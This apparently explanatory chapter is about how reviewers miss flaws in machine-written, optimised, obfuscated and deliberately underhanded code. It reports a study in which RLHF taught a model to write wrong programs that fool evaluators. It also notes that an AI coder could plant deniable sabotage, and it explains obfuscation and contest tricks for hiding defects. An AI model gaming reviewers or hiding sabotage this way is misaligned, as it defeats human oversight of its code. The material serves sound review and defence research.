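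To find out why reviewers miss things, Braz and colleagues gave 146 participants a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Most participants were developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted a vulnerability in the change, and participants didn't know the study was about security.

Eighty of them got a version open to SQL injection. It built a query in SQL, a database language, by pasting in an employee number exactly as the user had typed it. Typing `' or '1'='1` instead of a number would make the query's condition true for every employee. The other 66 got a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. For example, someone who booked −5 days of leave might end up with five more. Both flaws come from using input without checking it, and neither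 takes deep security knowledge to understand.

SQL injection was much easier to find. On the first review, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) reported it, while only 14 of 66 (21%) reported the unchecked quantity. SQL injection is in every security textbook, and one participant called it "literally school example". The unchecked quantity doesn't match a well-known pattern, so a reviewer has to think of entering a negative number and then work out what would happen. The same approach would have exposed the fault in `i != j`. A reviewer's good record on well-known flaws is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a flaw specific to the program they are reviewing.

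Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw, even though they knew it was in about 140 lines of code.

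The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, one that appeared only in an unusual case, to check that participants were making an effort. About half found it. Eight of those who missed the vulnerability, an unchecked quantity, said they had mistaken this bug for it. Across the whole group, though, finding the bug was not significantly linked to finding the vulnerability.

The participants were volunteers reading a stranger's code, and their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. Braz and colleagues accept that developers might pay more attention on their own projects, where mistakes have consequences for them. People who maintain a program also know what it is for and which inputs are likely, which should help. But the task was probably easier than real work in other ways, because the change was short and self-contained and participants had no other pull requests waiting. The volunteers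 were also a select group, since only 146 of the 472 people who opened the study's web page produced usable results. The percentages at a particular company could therefore be higher or lower. These conditions are less likely to explain the gap between the two flaws, because they were the same for both groups.

Years of experience didn't predict success here either, but reviewers did better on the first review if they reviewed code often or if they usually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

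### Telling reviewers what to look for

Many of those who found a flaw on the second look said they had been reading for other things the first time. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a plain instruction could fix that. They gave 150 people a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The change had two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

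One group just reviewed the code. Another received a definition of a vulnerability and a request to focus on security. The remaining two groups received the same request and a checklist as well, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit this particular change. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws. This is how many people in each group found them:

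| Instructions | Password in the log | Use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

One sentence of instruction made reviewers much more likely to find vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues report that they became eight times as likely to detect one, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws and all three instructed groups, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

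The checklists made no significant difference. Some participants ignored them or read them only after they had finished. Others read the relevant item but lacked the knowledge to apply it. For example, a reviewer who believes MD5 is safe will answer yes to an item on whether the program uses a safe method for passwords. One participant reported having judged MD5 "a good choice".

People in the uninstructed group may have been reading carefully, but for other things. One explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The instruction replaced the vague question of whether the code is all right with the much narrower one of whether it could ever expose someone's data. A reader can keep that narrower question in mind through 160 lines. Anyone who has to approve a machine-written program can narrow the question in the same way by writing down the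 behaviours they most want to rule out before they start reading.

Even with the plain instruction, more than half of the participants missed the password in the log. The experiment also couldn't show whether the instruction made people miss other faults, because the researchers had removed all the others they knew of from the code. Someone looking for leaked passwords may well miss a rounding error. Participants also received the instruction only once, for a change that contained two vulnerabilities. A developer who gets the same reminder on every pull request, most of them harmless, may soon stop paying attention to it.

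### When reviewers believe an AI wrote the code

Many companies tell their developers to be extra careful with AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study how developers exercise that care. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects. The researchers shortened the files and added some faults.

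They then labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, with a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so the quality of the code couldn't explain any difference in how people read it.

People spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label. The time rose from 15 seconds to about 20 for one six-line passage, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. The label made little difference on very short passages. Some of the extra time may have been a response to bright colour rather than to the mention of AI, because the label also highlighted the passage on the screen.

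The label didn't change how far people's eyes jumped as they read. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly. That conclusion relies heavily on one indirect measure. A reviewer may spend an extra five seconds thinking hard about a difficult line without moving their eyes any differently. Counting the faults that people found would have been a better test, but the researchers didn't do this, and they had told participants that nobody would assess their performance. We therefore don't know whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

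In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," said one engineer. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Two reviewers at the same company could therefore both follow a policy of extra care yet check for different things.

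One game developer said they would assume a colleague had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same complexity in AI-written code immediately struck them as odd. This suspicion could help reviewers catch flaws. In the earlier security experiments, reviewers sometimes missed a flaw because they assumed that the author or somebody else had already dealt with it.

Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as a list of requirements, and others read it first to learn what the code was for. A prompt is at least a rough specification, but each prompt in the study was a single sentence. One was an instruction to convert a request's data to a standard text format and set the headers. It didn't specify which headers to set or what to do with data that wouldn't convert. A reviewer using such a prompt still has to guess what the prompt's author wanted in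 the cases it leaves out.

### What review delivers besides defects

Developers review code to find faults, but also to pass on knowledge, stay aware of what the rest of the team is doing and share ownership of the program. Khojah and colleagues cite Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (2013) and more recent work for this finding. They also cite a 2014 study of open-source projects by Beller and colleagues, in which most changes resulting from review improved the code's structure or documentation, and a minority altered what the program did.

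A review can spread knowledge of the code even when it misses a fault. A reviewer who overlooks `i != j` still learns that `has_close_elements` exists, what it is for and where to look when the program stops on a list with repeated numbers. If a colleague wrote the function, the reviewer is the second person on the team who knows it, but if an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the only one. A team whose reviewer approves an agent's code without comment can therefore miss a chance to catch a defect and also end up with nobody who knows the code.

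Knowledge is also harder to pass on when the author is an agent. Braz and colleagues suggest that experienced developers could use reviews of their team's code to teach junior developers how to spot vulnerabilities. An agent can answer questions about its code as a colleague would, at any time and in any detail. But in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, incomplete comments made programmers more confident without making them more accurate, so a reviewer who has read only the agent's explanation shouldn't yet be counted as knowing the code.

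## Optimised and obfuscated programs

The code in those experiments was the kind people write for colleagues to read. Other programs are much harder to read, because a search procedure chose every instruction for speed or a programmer obscured the code on purpose.

### Programs found by search

Superoptimisation means searching for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that tries every instruction in a chosen set, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, and so on, stopping at the first one that works, whether or not people can follow it.

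One of Massalin's examples is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A programmer would normally write it with comparisons, and a C compiler turned that version into nine instructions. The search found a version with four, for Motorola's 68020 processor:

```
add.l  d0,d0
subx.l d1,d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1,d1
```

The number starts in d0, one of the processor's storage slots, and the answer ends up in d1. There are no comparisons. The program relies instead on the carry, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows the slot. The first instruction doubles d0, which pushes its sign into the carry. The next one subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1. The third replaces d0 with zero minus d0 minus the carry, and the last doubles d1 and adds the carry. Here is what happens to three numbers:

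| After | −5 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Massalin calls this logic "really convoluted" and then explains it in one paragraph. A patient reader can therefore find a reason why the program works, even though the search found the program without one. But that reason can easily be slightly wrong. According to Massalin's explanation, the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero. Doubling −2,147,483,648, the smallest number d0 can hold, leaves 0 in d0, so the explanation taken literally implies no carry and a final answer of −2. The program correctly returns −1, because the carry left by the second instruction makes the third one set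 the carry too.

Massalin's tests would not have settled this case. Massalin ran each candidate program on −1000, 0 and 456, and then on every number from −1024 to 1024. An earlier version of the search had checked each candidate logically for all inputs, but it checked only about 40 programs a second, compared with 50,000 using the tests. Massalin dropped the logical check and inspected the resulting programs by hand, which was practical because they were only about 4 to 13 instructions long. None of these programs had turned out to be wrong.

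DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for fast programs by trial and error, with a reward for correctness and speed. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it found routines that sort a few numbers. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written version.

The saving comes from the end of the routine, which takes three values A, B and C and should put the smallest first. The human version calculates min(A, B, C) for that position, while AlphaDev's calculates only min(A, B). Both versions then put the larger of B and min(A, C) in the middle and the larger of A and C last. If A, B and C are 5, 4 and 3, AlphaDev's version returns 4, 4, 5, losing the 3. A reviewer who read only this fragment would report a bug.

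But the routine is correct. An earlier step has already put B and C in order, so C can never be the only smallest value, and comparing it again would waste time. The fragment therefore receives 5, 3, 4 and returns 3, 4, 5. This is the problem of hidden dependence between parts of a program, in a routine of only 17 instructions. Anyone who removed the earlier step, or copied the fragment into another program, would introduce a defect without changing a line of the fragment.

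Mankowitz and colleagues could still be confident in the routine. It only compares and moves values, so its behaviour depends on the order of the three numbers, not their size. A few test inputs therefore cover every case. The team translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them for review, and they are now part of a standard C++ library that millions of people use. The new code sorts five numbers up to 70% faster, but the gain is only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 numbers. Reviewers receive few programs that are this short or have such a simple and complete specification.

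### Code that evolves

Searching for the shortest program removes every step the program can do without, including steps that would have helped a reader. Genetic programming has the opposite problem, because its programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. In this method, a computer keeps a population of programs, copies the ones that score best and makes random changes to the copies.

Suppose a program needs all ten of its lines, and each copy gets one random change. That change will probably break something. If the program also has 30 lines that calculate a value it never uses, only a quarter of the changes hit a line it needs. Copies of the padded program are more likely to survive, so the padding spreads even though it doesn't improve the score. A reader who can't tell which lines are padding has to work through all 40.

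FunSearch (built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues) and AlphaEvolve use a language model to edit programs instead of changing them at random. The model has learned from code that people wrote, so the evolved programs have ordinary loops and recognisable variable names. Both teams present this readability as an advantage. One of FunSearch's published programs, for a mathematical puzzle called the cap set problem, shows how far the claim holds.

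The cap set problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 points. The program scores every point, goes through them from highest score to lowest, and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line with two it has already kept. People wrote everything except the scoring function, which FunSearch evolved. The program found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496.

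The scoring function is about thirty lines long. It raises the score of points without zeros, and multiplies the score by 1.5 or 0.5 depending on whether certain coordinates match. Anyone who knows Python can calculate the score of a given point. A reader can also be sure that the program will never return three points on a line, because the hand-written part rules it out whatever the scores are. But a reader can't tell from the function why these multipliers lead to 512 points rather than 480, and the only way to find out how many points the program will return is to run it.

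Romera-Paredes and colleagues did learn something from reading one of their programs, written for a related problem. They noticed that the code treated some coordinates interchangeably, then searched only for solutions with that symmetry and got better results. The developers' claim is therefore fair for an expert who wants ideas, and for a reviewer who needs to know that the output is valid. It is too strong if "readable" means the reader can see why the program works so well.

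### When the target is a reviewer's approval

Training a model to write code that looks right can also, as a side effect, make the code harder to judge. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the programs written by a small model with seven billion parameters.

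The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, reviewers mostly judged a program by trying a couple of simple tests on it, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward matched people's judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other (0.63).

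Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after the training, but those programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they accepted 29.6% of the programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it.

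The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In one example, the trained model packed everything into nested loops and if-statements. Its program passed all the tests the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was in a short, separate `check` function, where reviewers could easily find it.

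Wen and colleagues think the students fell back on testing when they couldn't follow the code, and the model had learned to pass simple tests. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of unreadable code from the effect of passing those tests. A readable program that passed all of a reviewer's tests might have fooled the students too. The sample was also small, although nine of the ten students did worse on the trained model's programs, and the students spent slightly longer on them. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests instead, it misled people far less.

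This is a 2024 result from a small model and a deliberately weak reward, so its percentages don't apply to current coding agents. The mechanism may well still matter, because the code became less readable even though nothing in the reward concerned readability.

### Is model-written code harder to read?

More recent studies have measured the code that current models write, and most of them calculate a number from the text instead of asking people to read it. A common measure is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the program can take more than one path. The Collatz loop scores 3, which counts as very simple, so a low score can't show that a reader can predict what the code does.

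Models write single functions about as readably as people do. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human programmers on 2,735 Python tasks. Its scoring system rated the models' code as more readable in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and in 51% on programming puzzles. These narrow margins don't mean much, because the system's ratings matched people's only about three quarters of the time when it was tested on code they had already labelled readable or unreadable.

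Ye and colleagues also read pairs of programs themselves. When the human version was the less readable one, it most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. The models' most common fault was needless complexity, followed by comments that repeated what the code already made clear. They looked at the best of five models' answers to each task, so a typical answer may have more of these faults.

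Older comparisons are also mixed. In *code_transformed* (2025), nearly all the models wrote simpler C and C++ than people did, but all of them wrote more complex Python. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in the models' Python than in people's, but some of the models' solutions to the hardest tasks had structural problems that the human solutions didn't have.

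Agents' changes to real projects are also hard to sum up in one verdict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents with people. Claude Code's changes typically nested code four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and people, but they were also much bigger, with a median of 495 lines. Which agent or person wrote a change explained only about 1% of the variation in nesting. The amount of commenting differed more, with comments making up 7.6% of the added code in Claude Code's median change and none in the median change from people or from two of the agents.

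*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) likewise reports little difference between agents and people on traditional measures such as complexity, but the agents' code was nearly twice as redundant, with an average score of 0.29 compared with 0.15 for human code. Each copy may be easy to read, but the reader has to check whether the copies are the same, and someone who fixes a defect in one has to find the others.

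Small increases in complexity can also build up. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers agents' pull requests that nobody discussed. Of these, 36.9% made the code more complex and only 3.2% made it simpler. Part of this is unavoidable, since almost any new feature needs another if-statement. That is a weaker excuse for the changes in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026), where agents had set out to make code more readable. They made it longer in 71.5% of cases and reduced its complexity in only 9.7%. These figures don't prove that the agents failed, because longer code can be clearer, for example when it names intermediate results.

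*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how this builds up. It gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements arrived in stages. In one, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to extend it to other languages. At each stage, the agent works from its own earlier code with no memory of writing it.

One of the study's measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that is in a few big functions. Each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the percentage of the total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 30 and ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The big function weighs 30 × 10 = 300 and the small ones weigh 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 in total, so erosion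 is 300/420, about 71%.

Thirteen of the 15 models in the study averaged between 64% and 76% erosion. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is imperfect because those projects are different programs and the agents were told only to solve the problem. Asking agents for better code made it cleaner at the start but didn't slow the decline. Newer models weren't always better. Average erosion fell from 73% to 49% between OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% to 76% between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

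It is still unclear whether these numbers predict trouble for whoever works on the code next. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, though with agents in place of people. They removed the bodies of some functions in real projects and had an agent write new ones. An agent then attempted another task that required changing the same code, once starting from the human version and once from the agent's version.

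The agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The tests for the follow-on task came from the original project, which may have favoured the human version. The usual complexity measures mostly didn't explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Patel and colleagues had tested that both versions did the same job before the follow-on task began, so the existing tests hadn't detected these differences. A reviewer who judges code by how tidy it looks would probably miss them too.

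### Making code hard to read on purpose

None of these systems set out to confuse anyone, but obfuscation tools do. Here is a harmless function that adds up the positive numbers in a list:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

And here is a version that returns the same answer for any list of numbers:

```
def f(a):
    b, c, d = 0, 0, 3
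    while d != 7:
        if d == 3:
            d = 5 if c < len(a) else 7
        elif d == 5:
            d = 1 if a[c] > 0 else 4
        elif d == 1:
            if (c * c + c) % 2 == 0:
                b = b + a[c]
            else:
                b = b - c
            d = 4
        elif d == 4:
            c, d = c + 1, 3
    return b
```

This version combines three standard techniques. Renaming replaces `total` and `prices` with `f` and `a`, which removes the clues to the function's purpose. Control-flow flattening cuts the function into pieces and puts them at the same level inside one loop. The variable `d` determines which piece runs next, so their order on the page no longer shows the order in which they run. For the list [4, −2], `d` takes the values 3, 5, 1, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 7.

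An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same outcome but doesn't look as if it does. In this code, it is `(c * c + c) % 2 == 0`. Since c² + c equals c(c + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, the condition is always true. The line `b = b - c` never runs, but a reader has to do algebra to know they can ignore it.

In the fourth technique, virtualisation, the tool invents an instruction set, translates the function into those instructions, encoded as a list of numbers, and adds a small interpreter to run them. A reader sees only the interpreter and the numbers, and has to work out what each number means before starting on the function itself.

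The obfuscated function's cyclomatic complexity is 9, compared with 3 for the original. That is still below the threshold at which *SlopCodeBench* counts a function as complex. A company that used the same threshold to screen code for readability would accept the obfuscated function.

### Contest winners and confused readers

Some programmers obfuscate code for fun. The International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), which began in 1984, rewards programs that work properly but are as hard as possible to understand from their source code. The judges announced the winners of its 29th round in June 2026. The IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* lists 22 winners, including a Game Boy emulator and a program that plays Pong with its own source code. Gizmodo's *The World’s Weirdest Coding Contest Honors the Most Unreadable Programs* describes another winner, which simulates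 digging a hole straight through the Earth.

C mostly ignores spaces and line breaks, so contestants can also arrange their code into pictures or words. The organisers publish the programs with explanations and invite people to figure out how each one works.

Even experts struggle with this. Gizmodo reports that the security researcher LaurieWired tried to predict what the previous round's winners did and was right about half the time. She worked from decompiled versions, which a tool had reconstructed from machine code. Decompiling loses the programmer's names but also removes layout tricks, so it is unclear whether this made the task harder or easier. She was also only guessing each program's purpose, which is far less than vouching for everything it does.

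Small patterns in code can also confuse readers. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein and colleagues took small patterns from past winners of the contest and asked 73 people to work out the output of short pieces of C, some with a confusing pattern and some with a plainer equivalent. Of the 19 patterns, 15 made people significantly more likely to get the output wrong. For example, C treats a number that starts with 0 as octal (base 8), so a program that prints `013` as an ordinary number displays 11. The patterns also appear in ordinary software, where they aren't meant to confuse anyone.

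A misreading of this kind is more dangerous than confusion, because the reader doesn't know that anything is wrong. Someone who has never heard of octal numbers will read `013` as 13 and move on.

Other experiments tested whether obfuscation stops people from understanding or changing a program. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation techniques* (2014), Ceccato and colleagues gave students at four universities two Java programs, either plain or obfuscated, and asked them to do tasks such as changing what the program did. Across five experiments, they found that renaming was a better defence than opaque predicates, although it is a much simpler technique. A likely explanation is that a reader can run the program to see which branches it never takes, but can't recover the original names that way.

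Names matter in machine-written code too, because an accurate name may be the only part of the code that shows what it is for, so a misleading one can do a lot of harm.

Hänsch and colleagues repeated part of this work with 66 students in *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (2018). The more experienced students understood the programs better overall, but obfuscation considerably reduced their advantage. Experienced programmers probably read quickly because they recognise patterns and names, and obfuscation removes both. A company therefore can't assume that a senior reviewer will understand obfuscated code that a junior one couldn't.

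### Programs that hide a key

The WhibOx contests tested how long obfuscated code could hide a secret key from skilled attackers. Their name comes from white-box cryptography, where "white-box" means that the attacker can see the code, even if no one understands it. In the 2017 contest, designers published C programs that encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher, and anyone could try to extract the secret key built into each program.

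Attackers broke all 94 programs, and the toughest lasted 28 days. In 2019, three of the 27 entries were still unbroken when the contest closed, but cryptographers later extracted their keys too. In 2021, the programs produced digital signatures instead, and attackers again broke every one.

These results might suggest that determined experts can understand any code, but attackers often didn't need to understand it. A common method is to run the program on many inputs, record the values that pass through its memory, and look for values that match a guess about part of the key. This can reveal the key while most of the code remains a mystery. It works because the attacker is looking for one specific thing and can easily check whether they have found it. A reviewer who has to rule out every kind of unwanted behaviour has no such shortcut. (Whether any program could keep its key secret for ever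 is a question for mathematicians.)

### Refusing what nobody can read

A reviewer who can't work out what a program like `f` does in the time they have can refuse it and ask for a readable version. An honest author loses little by this, especially if an agent can rewrite the code in a few minutes. The reviewer should then treat the new version as a new program, because rewriting can change what the code does.

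Unreadable code is sometimes worth keeping, for example because it is fast, as AlphaDev's sorting routines are. The author can then supply a plain version that does the same job, so the reviewer can read it and compare the two versions' outputs. This comparison proves that the versions are equivalent only if it covers every case, as it can when sorting three numbers. Otherwise, the reviewer is accepting the fast version on the basis of tests and should say so.

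Refusing code on these grounds depends on the reviewer noticing that they are lost. `f` makes that obvious, but `013` doesn't.

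## Defects hidden in innocent-looking code

In 2003, somebody tried to hide a defect in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In C, `=` stores a value and `==` compares values. As Wheeler recounts in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), the attacker wrote `=` where `==` belonged. The line seemed to check whether the user was the administrator, but it made them the administrator. The kernel's developers didn't have to spot the missing character to become suspicious, because the change hadn't come through their usual approval channel.

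### A contest for code that looks honest

Programmers also write underhanded code for sport. Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest eight times between 2005 and 2015. For each round he set a simple data-processing task and a malicious behavior, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from transactions. Contestants had to write a program that did the task and hid the malicious behavior in code that looked trustworthy to other programmers.

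Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) gives scoring rules that are nearly the opposite of those for obfuscated code. Short, readable programs earned more points because it is harder to hide a bug in them. Visual tricks, such as a letter l that looks like the digit 1, counted as much as deep technical ones. Programs also scored higher if they still looked innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting, and irony, such as a bug in error-checking code, earned extra points. Contestants explained their trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the program without knowing where to look.

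Bugs also earned more if their author could plausibly deny having planted them. A deniable defect protects its author even after somebody finds it. If a reviewer discovers code that emails passwords to a stranger, the author loses their job and colleagues check everything else they wrote. But an author caught with a wrong comparison sign apologises and fixes it, and their next change gets no extra scrutiny. Honest programmers make the same mistake, so the reviewer can't infer intent from the defect. An AI system that writes code could plant such a defect too, and its reviewers would find it just as hard to tell sabotage from a slip.

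For the 2015 round, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each wants proof that the other isn't destroying fakes. An inspector can measure a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a row of counts with peaks that reveal plutonium and other materials. But the spectrum also contains secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree to have a program compare it with a reference spectrum and show the inspector only a yes or a no.

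Contestants wrote the comparison function, which had to reject ordinary mismatches reliably but accept a fake under some unusual condition the host country could arrange. Craver received more than 40 entries and delayed the results so that the sponsor could consider the entries from an inspector's point of view.

Hidden defects are a real problem in arms control. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, inspectors had no standards for writing or reviewing verification software. They could gain confidence in the hardware, for example by picking machines at random and taking them apart, but there was no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

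### Entries that gave themselves away

About a third of the entries used the same trick. Some calculations, such as 0/0, have no meaningful result, and many languages then store a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something comes out false. Compare these two lines of C, each of which returns 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch:

```
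return score < threshold ? 0 : 1;
return score >= threshold ? 1 : 0;
```

In a contest to hide defects in innocent-looking code, programs had to accept or reject a warhead by comparing a score with a threshold. One way to write the check is to reject a score below the threshold and accept everything else. Another is to accept a score that reaches the threshold and reject everything else. The two versions agree on every ordinary number, and most readers would treat them as equivalent. But if the score is NaN ("not a number"), the first version accepts the warhead and the second rejects it. A contestant who used the first version then only needed a way for a strange input to produce NaN.

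Craver mostly kept these entries off his shortlist. Some relied on the host country being able to alter the program's input directly, which he thought unrealistic. Others divided by a number without first checking that it wasn't zero, which he says strikes a C programmer like "watching a toddler playing with a steak knife". One contestant, Michael Dunphy, dealt with this by including a check for zero and NaN, so a reviewer looking for a zero check would have found one. The check recorded any problem in an error flag, but because of one missing character, the function changed only its own copy of the flag, and the flag used by the rest of the program didn't record the error.

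Josh Lospinoso's entry relied on a typo. In C, `isinf` tests whether a number is infinite, and `sinf` calculates a sine. The program should have called `isinf` twice in a row but called `sinf` the second time. C treats any nonzero number as true, and a sine is rarely exactly zero, so the test nearly always passes. It would be hard to prove that the typo was deliberate. But the bug mattered only if the scan contained absurdly high values, and Craver doubted that a real object could produce them.

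A planted defect therefore needs a trigger that its author can produce and that almost never occurs by accident. In some entries the trigger was a property of the scanned object, and in others it was a condition of the computer. Stephen Oman's program divided each count by the length of the scan, calculated as the end time minus the start time. This is correct as long as the clock runs forwards. If somebody sets the clock back during the scan, the length is negative, all the counts become negative, and a later test that a peak isn't too large always passes. A reviewer can confirm each step and still not think about the clock. Inspection experts told Craver that they couldn't rule out such tampering, because the host country might have custody of the machine. He still tended to prefer triggers in the data, since they need no extra assumptions.

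### Two files and one name

The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a program of 66 lines in three files, which a reviewer working at 200 lines an hour would finish in 20 minutes. It checks that the scan isn't suspiciously weak, smooths both spectra to bring out the peaks, and compares them by a standard method. It contains no odd calculation or broken check. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) invites readers to look for the flaw before they open his explanation. He also supplied a page of "official documentation" with the warning that it "may or may not be misleading".

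The flaw is that two files in Åkesson's program use the type name `float_t` for different number formats. C has two common formats for fractional numbers, one taking up eight bytes and the other four. One file gets the definition of `float_t` from a short header that Åkesson wrote, where it means the eight-byte format. The other gets it from C's standard mathematics library, where it normally means the four-byte format. The first file passes a list of eight-byte numbers to a function in the second, which reads them as four-byte numbers.

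Suppose one clerk writes four numbers in boxes eight digits wide, and another clerk has instructions to read four numbers from boxes four digits wide:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 12000000 | 34000000 | 56000000 | 78000000 |
| Read | 1200 | 0000 | 3400 | 0000 |

The second clerk gets four numbers, as expected, but two are empty, and the last two that the first clerk wrote are missing. Åkesson's program likewise ignores half of the spectrum, and it distorts the other half because the two formats divide up their bits differently. A count of 10 becomes about 2.56 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.48, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The program distorts both spectra in the same way, so a real warhead still matches, but a fake with only a little fissile material can match too.

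Each file is correct if `float_t` means what its author seems to intend. A reviewer could check the header, where a comment describes the definition as the desired precision, and then the comparison function, which is textbook code, and find nothing wrong in either. To catch the problem, they would have to ask whether `float_t` means the same thing in both files. This is another case of two parts that a reader can approve separately but not together, even though the whole program is about two pages long.

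The compiler doesn't catch the problem because C compilers translate each file separately. The linker, which joins the results, matches functions by name and doesn't normally compare the types of their arguments. If the second file had also included Åkesson's header, the compiler would have seen two conflicting definitions of `float_t` and stopped with an error. Many C projects already require every file to include the header that describes its own functions. A reviewer who enforced this rule would have exposed the winning entry even without suspecting it.

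Even someone who noticed both definitions would need to know which system the program would run on, because the trick works on 64-bit systems but not on 32-bit x86 Linux (Åkesson, 2015). Åkesson also assumed that the counts were whole numbers no larger than about a million, because the distortion depends on how the formats store such numbers. These assumptions are reasonable for gamma-ray counts, and nothing in the code draws attention to them.

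Craver praised the program because it used a realistic method, misbehaved under conditions an adversary could arrange, and looked innocent except for the type confusion. His judgement is strong evidence that such programs exist, but not of how often reviewers would miss them, since he was choosing the best of more than 40 entries and knew that every one contained a trick.

### What simple checks catch

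Underhanded programmers have to imitate honest mistakes, and tools already exist to find such mistakes. Wheeler, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, wanted to know how much underhanded code those tools would catch. He used the entries to an earlier competition, the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, which were underhanded despite the contest's name. The programs appeared to count votes correctly but were written to miscount them, some only on election day.

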